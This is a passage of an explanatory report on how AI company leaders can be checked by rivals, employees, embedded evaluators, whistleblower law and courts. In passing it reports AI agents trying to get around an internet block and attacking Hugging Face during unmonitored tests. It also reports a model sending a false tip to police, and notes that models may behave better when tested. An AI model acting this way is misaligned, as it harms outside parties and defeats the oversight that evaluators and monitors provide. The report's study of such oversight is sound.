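Countries could also make smaller deals. Amodei thinks the easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to limit how fast AI improves itself. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. In his November essay, he welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But companies can't negotiate treaties on a government's behalf, and ABC News lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

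### How far does pressure excuse a leader?

Competition is a poor excuse for failing to do something a company could have done alone. No rival forced OpenAI's executives to run hacking tests without proper monitors, or kept them from calling the Australian government. Monitoring takes computing power, which is a handicap in a race, but OpenAI has since accepted it. Leaders can also hold back a finished model, move staff to safety work or keep a new model out of research for a while. Competition is a much better excuse for the speed of the industry as a whole. There, it is fairer to judge leaders by whether they have pressed for common limits and let outsiders check their own companies.

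The hardest case is stopping altogether. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised the view that a company which fears AI must stop building it whatever its rivals do, which he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his case. Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants the most careful companies to be in front, with time to make their AI safe before the careless ones catch up. Companies that had already stopped could not do that. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander said his second choice was a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

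Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that Alexander's fallback plan fails this test because everyone in a race can believe they are the good side. The industry's history supports him, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and two companies are now racing instead of one.

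Alexander's fallback also requires a lead large enough to allow a slowdown. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it most needs to stop and work on safety. If that is right, a company that waits until the end to slow down will have almost no time to do so.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, makes a more practical proposal. One company would stop research into new capabilities, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move people to safety work and existing products. It would resume the research if other companies did not follow. Irving admits that companies find it hard to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing. But such a pause limits what the company can lose, and it would test the claim that nobody else would stop, which leaders can otherwise make without evidence. Anthropic's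 six-week delay is fairly close to this proposal, but Anthropic has presented it as time for its own safety work, not as an offer that rivals could match.

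## Can employees and outside evaluators check the leaders?

Employees and outside evaluators can show the public that a leader's account of a model is wrong, but neither can stop a release. Employees often know what executives knew, yet the law protects few of them if they reveal it. Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, under terms that the companies agreed to voluntarily and can withdraw.

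### Leave or complain?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation goes wrong, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers notice if enough people leave, but they may never learn why. They can learn the reasons from complaints, but complaining takes more effort than leaving, and managers can ignore it. They are more likely to listen to someone who could leave. Yet the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its best critics.

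Staff at OpenAI have tried both protesting and resigning. After the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of them threatened to leave together, and he returned within days. The two employees who emailed executives about unmonitored tests before the Hugging Face attack didn't have that kind of support, and the executives prioritized the launch date. When Jan Leike and Miles Brundage resigned in 2024, OpenAI lost two senior people who thought it was unprepared for what it was building.

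Hirschman also noticed that exit is incomplete when an organisation's failures affect everybody. A customer who dislikes a car can buy another make, but a researcher who thinks her employer may cause a catastrophe will still be exposed to it after she resigns. That gives her a reason to stay and argue, and it can also become an excuse for staying too long. Hirschman thought this had happened to American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. The researcher could instead resign and criticise the company from outside.

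### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI without enough caution. He called for more coordination across the industry and argued that companies should not keep decisions about safety to themselves. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that he also urged workers not to underestimate self-improving AI. He was one of several AI employees to resign publicly over safety, as *'Gambling with our lives'* recounts.

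Coxon's warning is more credible because he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. He was criticising his own line of work, and he had seen it at two companies. But his warning was mainly a judgement about where the race was heading, and outsiders can't check that the way they could check a hidden test result.

The effect of the resignation is also hard to judge. Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing three days after the news broke, but he had probably begun writing it earlier, and he gave other reasons for it. Coxon's post added to the political pressure that week, but his departure also left one fewer worried person working on pretraining at Anthropic.

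### A letter that the bosses signed too

Employees spoke up in much larger numbers in their letter of July 28, *Pacing the Frontier*. It opened with 1,134 signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked Washington for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

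Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Amodei signed the letter, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist.

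Employees risk little by signing a letter that their chief executive has also signed, but such a letter puts little pressure on him. The signatories addressed their demand to the government and accepted their leaders' argument about the disadvantages of slowing down alone. Mowshowitz called the letter the most important open letter in years, partly because such wide support showed that something could be done. He may be right about its effect on legislators, who can no longer assume that the people building AI would all resist a slowdown. The letter would have been a stronger check on the leaders if it had demanded something they could do themselves, such as telling all staff when the safety reviewers had advised against a launch.

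### What could people say after leaving OpenAI?

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and not to reveal that they had made the promise, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

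Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the provision and that he had not known about it. Piper then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back vested equity. He may have been telling the truth, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. OpenAI removed the terms from its exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and in July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

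In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, and asked for protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and a company could do something very dangerous with AI without breaking any law or regulation.

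### Whom does California protect?

California partly filled this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It bars a developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules, for example by making false statements about such a risk. For this purpose, a catastrophe is a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

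The employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If the company fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have fired her anyway.

But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose a tester finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, and her company plans to release the model without safeguards. SB 53 protects her if she tells the attorney general, but not if she tells a newspaper. A pretraining researcher who sends the same report is probably not covered. An older California law protects him if he reports a breach of the law, but a dangerous plan may be legal. SB 53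 also leaves out contractors, former employees and outside evaluators. Coxon fell outside it because of his job and because he gave his warning publicly.

The damage threshold excludes many of the 2026 incidents. If an employee had told the attorney general that OpenAI was keeping quiet about the German wiki, she would have struggled to connect spam on a website to 50 deaths. Instead, she would have needed to show that the company had broken one of SB 53's reporting rules.

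Larger developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them. But if someone had used the channel when OpenAI's agents first tried to get around their internet block in early May, the company could legally have waited until early August, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, to tell its directors.

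### Why put evaluators inside the company?

Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why this is inadequate in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm during internal use, long before its release. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which nobody can learn from the model alone. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened earlier in development.

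An embedded evaluator has continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and records. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give such access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The team's six members have company equipment and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises, but it can require narrow redactions.

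Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some evidence would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and it has held early talks with Hugging Face. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

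Access helps little if evaluators don't know what to look for. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator check the first one's work, which matters when only six outsiders have seen the evidence.

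### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced pilots with four organisations, each with a defined task.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers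 monitor and debug training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material, although Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

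The rules on conversations are especially restrictive for evaluators who want to know what executives did. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells someone from Apollo over lunch that a manager ignored an alarm. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If the engineer is not on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

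Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

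OpenAI has good reasons for some of its limits. Every outsider with access to a model is another person a thief could target. Earlier in 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish, a principle it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Software companies ask the same of people who find security flaws. But OpenAI could use that time to launch a model before customers learn what is wrong with it.

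OpenAI bans Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, and security is a weaker reason for this ban. Keeping technical details secret might stop a thief, but the public also has an interest in knowing whether such a model lies or breaks out of its test environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a product for sale. If Transluce studied a similar model, these terms would prevent it from telling the public what it found.

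Under Transluce's agreement, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee. For at least one topic, the committee will no longer have to rely on management's briefings. This part of the agreement is better than anything Anthropic announced in October.

### Are they like bank examiners?

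Amodei justified embedded evaluators by comparing them with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The table compares the two companies' arrangements with those of American federal bank examiners.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Federal bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Internal tools and systems, almost as much as Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope | The bank's books and records, by law |
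| **Funding** | METR raises its own money; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace | For national banks, fees that the banks must pay |
| **Right to publish** | Yes, without a veto but with redactions | Yes, with redactions and possible delays; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | No, examination reports are confidential |
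| **Who can end it** | Anthropic or METR | The pilots for Transluce and Apollo expire after six weeks and four months; OpenAI decides on further access | The government, but not the bank |
| **Power to stop a release** | None | None, though Transluce can appeal to the board's safety committee | Their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives |

Karpf argues that the comparison fails, as banks have supervisors only because the government requires them. He writes that such monitoring doesn't work without that requirement and the threat of large fines. The last two rows of the table support him. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic could let METR's access lapse before a difficult launch. It would get bad publicity, but no law would stop it. Amodei partly accepts the point, since he wants governments to require evaluators at other frontier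 developers.

Legal power isn't enough if regulators don't use it firmly. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Governments can also tell their examiners to be less strict. Recent American policies have made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap those policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

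Unlike bank examiners, METR can tell the public what it thinks while a problem can still be fixed. Its only way to penalize a company is publicity, which may have become more effective since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, because investors now have a reason to read METR's reports. The listing also gives Anthropic's leaders a stronger motive to keep those reports mild.

### Is METR independent enough?

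In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. As evidence that METR lacks independence, he quotes its own disclosure that some of its people have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic.

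Karpf expects money to further weaken evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills, earning $80,000 and working beside the company's employees, would eventually apply to join them and might not want to offend the company beforehand. If the companies paid evaluators enough to prevent this, the evaluators would depend on them directly. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning tens of millions of dollars a year from it.

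Arthur Andersen is a poor comparison for METR, which does not sell audits to Anthropic. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably pay far more than Karpf's $80,000. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they sell model use, and it can't do its main work without that access. Even an evaluator with its own money may hesitate to publish something that could stop a company from inviting it back.

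METR claims less than its critics suppose, which answers some of this criticism. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". This is reasonable, but it leaves Anthropic with a problem, because Amodei wants evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. That rule would still allow evaluators to assess a close friend's work.

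The revolving door between evaluators and AI companies is easier to slow. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving from one side to the other. A wait of a year or two would give evaluators less to gain by pleasing a future employer, but good candidates might turn down a job that kept them out of the best-paid work in their field.

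Gyges's complaint about staffing is harder to address with a rule. Six people can study one question thoroughly, such as how much AI has sped up research, but they can't follow every training run at a large company. They have to choose what to examine, and they may not know which team has the problem until an employee is willing to tell them.

### What have the evaluators found?

Before METR's team moved in, METR had already criticized Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing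 answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion that the risk was low mainly on evidence that appeared after the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

METR, which had broader access, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, covering the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that judges whether it has reached its own threshold is tempted to conclude that it hasn't. METR couldn't make Anthropic change its answer, but readers now know that informed outsiders doubt it.

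A second METR report from the same day covers how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research. In August the company had told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

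The public statement was true by a margin of 1.5%, but its wording suggested a much lower number. An evaluator can catch this only by reading the private documents. It is much less serious than a hidden break-in, but the speed of AI research is one of Amodei's two main reasons for wanting to slow down, so Anthropic had good reason to describe it carefully. To judge the company's leaders, we would also want to know who chose the public wording and whether anyone objected.

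The same report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), exposed a weakness in the arrangement. It states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative. These redactions are hard to call narrow. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

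Even so, NPR found that the report had raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds its own successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation. But most readers can't check the conclusions and now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Someone with no stake in Anthropic's sales should read the full version. Anthropic could give it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have the right to elect most of the company's directors, so they could act on a finding, whereas METR can only publish it.

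## Can leaders be held personally liable?

Courts can already make the leader of an AI company pay for harm they personally helped cause, but no court is known to have done so for harm involving an AI model. Florida, Texas and a growing number of families are trying to make Sam Altman the first leader to pay for such harm. Usually the company pays, and its leaders lose money only through a fall in the value of their shares.

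### Why the company usually pays

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it, so its debts are its own. A plaintiff who wants the owners to pay those debts has to persuade a court to "pierce the corporate veil". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Florida's test. The plaintiff must show that an owner dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that the owner used the company for fraud or another improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. Owning most of the shares is not enough. Under a test like this, Elon Musk's 85% of the votes at SpaceX would not by itself make him pay for damage done by Grok.

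Even leaders who lose in court seldom pay with their own money. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, generally lets a company cover its officers' legal costs and damages if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its interests. The company can also buy insurance for claims that it may not cover itself. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything from their own pockets. Chief executives run a greater risk because they make more of the decisions, but they usually have the same protection.

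Leaders also benefit from the business judgment rule, under which judges won't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake. If OpenAI's directors approved a launch after reading the evidence, and the launch then cost the company billions, the rule would probably protect them from lawsuits by investors. But the rule applies to claims by or on behalf of the company, and a stranger whom the company has injured can sue under ordinary negligence law.

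### Taking part in a wrongful act

A chief executive who orders something careless is liable along with the company, just as a delivery driver who carelessly runs someone over is liable along with his employer. The victim does not need to pierce the corporate veil, because she is suing the executive for his own act. California's Supreme Court applied this principle to directors in 1986, after a condominium association made a resident remove the lights outside her home and an intruder attacked her. The court held that she could sue the association's directors if they had authorised the careless act, or if they should have known of a danger under their control and negligently failed to deal with it. She also had to show that a prudent person who knew what they knew would have acted differently.

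This route fits a release decision better than any other existing way of holding a leader liable. Anyone the release injures can sue. At OpenAI, the plaintiff would know whom to name, because Altman or his designate makes release decisions, and the safety reviewers' reports would help to show what that person knew. Meta and Google DeepMind assign the decision to groups, so a plaintiff would first have to find out who took part. A company can therefore protect its leaders by keeping its procedures vague, even though good safety rules require clear ones.

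The plaintiff would still have to prove that releasing the model was careless and that the release caused the harm. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The chief executive will blame the criminal and may add that a rival's model could have done the same.

### Ignoring red flags

Shareholders can instead sue directors under a rule named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a health care company. The National Law Review explains that directors must set up a system that brings them information about serious problems, monitor it and respond to "red flags". A shareholder who sues must prove bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, so carelessness is not enough. The suit is on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the family of someone killed by its product.

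In January 2023 a Delaware judge extended this duty from directors to officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of consciously ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge found the accusation detailed enough for the case to proceed (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*). The opinion, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), points out that relevant information reaches a board only if officers pass it on.

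Five weeks later the same judge dismissed the case because the shareholders had not alleged enough to suggest that the directors acted in bad faith, according to JD Supra. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that this also ended the claim against Fairhurst, because a board normally decides whether its company should sue someone, and shareholders can take over only if they show that the board can't decide fairly. Lawyers cite the judge's earlier decision for holding officers accountable, but no officer had to pay anything because of it.

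Boeing's shareholders had more success suing its directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. A Delaware judge let their claim proceed in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

The emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives about unmonitored tests are the kind of red flag these cases depend on. After the McDonald's ruling, a shareholder could sue the executives who answered those emails, but would have to show that they knew the monitoring was inadequate, not merely that they misjudged it. OpenAI's shares also aren't publicly traded, and its investors have little reason to sue the people they rely on to make those shares valuable. Anthropic's leaders have been more exposed to such suits since November, when the public began buying its shares. At any of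 these companies, shareholders could more easily challenge a release that broke a safety law than one that was legal but reckless, because Delaware judges are reluctant to treat taking a business risk as bad faith.

### A crime without a guilty mind

John Park ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, warned him by letter, and found signs of rats again when they returned. Park said he had asked his staff about the problem and believed they were dealing with it. Prosecutors charged him personally under federal food law. He was convicted and fined $250, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975).

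Under this "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, prosecutors must show that an executive's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. They need not prove that he took part in it or knew of it. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. Penalties have become harsher since Park's time. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg producers, a father and son, to three months in prison each after their company's eggs gave thousands of people salmonella. Prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

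The doctrine would suit decisions about releasing a model well, because Altman has the authority to stop a release. But Kelley Drye's *Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* traces it to statutes that regulate specific dangers, and no federal statute makes it a crime to release an unsafe model. Congress would have to pass such a law, and only prosecutors could enforce it.

Florida is trying to apply ordinary criminal law. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating whether ChatGPT had acted as an accomplice by advising the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that he was considering charges against the corporation. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, his office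 also demanded charts listing OpenAI's executives and senior managers on three dates, so prosecutors at least want to know who was in charge.

### Who has sued AI executives?

Most of the lawsuits that name an AI executive concern chatbots and vulnerable users. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025, and that August his parents sued the company and "Sam Altman individually", according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the question at trial would be whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

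OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it had to respond to the allegations because it was a defendant. In its answer to the court that November, it denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had misused ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The table separates what plaintiffs say about the leaders from what courts have done. None of the rulings found that a leader did anything wrong.

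| Case | Leaders sued | What the plaintiffs allege | What has happened in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, October 2024 | Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas | They designed much of the model and founded the company to avoid Google's safety rules | In May 2025 the judge refused, for the time being, to dismiss the founders |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025 | Altman | He rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT | A judge grouped the case with 12 others in January 2026 |
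| *Lacey v. OpenAI*, November 2025 | Altman | He intentionally cut safety testing | It is in the same group |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, December 2025 | Altman | The defendants designed ChatGPT carelessly and gave no warning of the risks | In April 2026 a judge refused to halt the case |
| Florida's suit, June 2026 | Altman | He directed ChatGPT's safety policies and chose its features | No reported finding |
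| Texas's suit, October 2026 | Altman | He deceived consumers about safety | No reported finding |

The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) explains that grouping the San Francisco cases helps manage shared evidence and legal questions. By July the group had grown to about two dozen cases. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families, one of them from Lebanon, who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

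*Lyons* concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the lawsuit because a related case was already in state court. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that the judge doubted the state case would resolve every issue. His ruling was about which court should hear the dispute and did not address Altman's conduct.

Executives who are sued often begin by arguing that the court has no jurisdiction over them. Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, argued this in Florida after Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. The judge gave Garcia time to gather evidence on jurisdiction and allowed the founders to raise the argument again, which Shazeer did within months. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation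 in Texas* (2025) records that they had made a similar argument in a Texas case. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google, so no jury decided whether the founders were to blame. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names both men.

The families suing Altman in California should not face this obstacle, because he lives there, but Florida does. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) addresses it by alleging that he "actively and personally participated" in conduct that harmed Floridians. If the state proves that, it will also have proved much of what it needs to hold him liable. The allegation is so far unproven, and much of what the complaint says about his character comes from a magazine article.

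Texas wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert who would have to approve new models. In *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, Smalley (2026) calls the attempt to make Altman personally liable unusual and notes that the attorney general, Ken Paxton, was then in a close race for the Senate. Paxton's motives don't affect whether the allegations are true, though they might affect how readily he settles.

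Eight other states sued OpenAI on October 14, also accusing it of making false claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the company's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as part of a façade. If judges accept that argument, a company that breaks a voluntary promise, and any executive who repeated it in public, may have to defend themselves under consumer law.

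The break-ins of 2026 have led to far fewer lawsuits against individuals. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names no executives. The nonprofits want a court order rather than damages, and an order against a company also binds the people who run it. They would also have struggled to choose whom to name, because outsiders don't know who approved the tests.

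### What happened when chief executives had to sign

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company must sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, that they have checked the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors about any serious weakness. A chief executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is wilful.

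Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by more than $2 billion, was the first chief executive charged under this law. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A signature proves that the chief executive saw the report, but prosecutors must also show that he knew it was false.

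Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), found that after 2002 companies did less to inflate their reported profits through accounting assumptions, but more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending shortly before a report. The certifications can't explain all of this change, because the act also tightened the rules for auditors, and the scandals had made people more careful about accounts.

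For a release, the chief executive would sign a statement that he had read the test results, that the public safety report was not misleading, and that he had told the board and outside evaluators about every serious unresolved problem. If a model's tests had run without proper monitoring, Altman or his designate could have signed honestly only if he disclosed the employees' warning. But a chief executive could truthfully certify that a model was dangerous and still release it, so the certificate would not make any model safe. If companies reacted as they did to the accounting rules, they might also move risky work into internal use, where nobody would have to sign.

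### Naming someone before anything goes wrong

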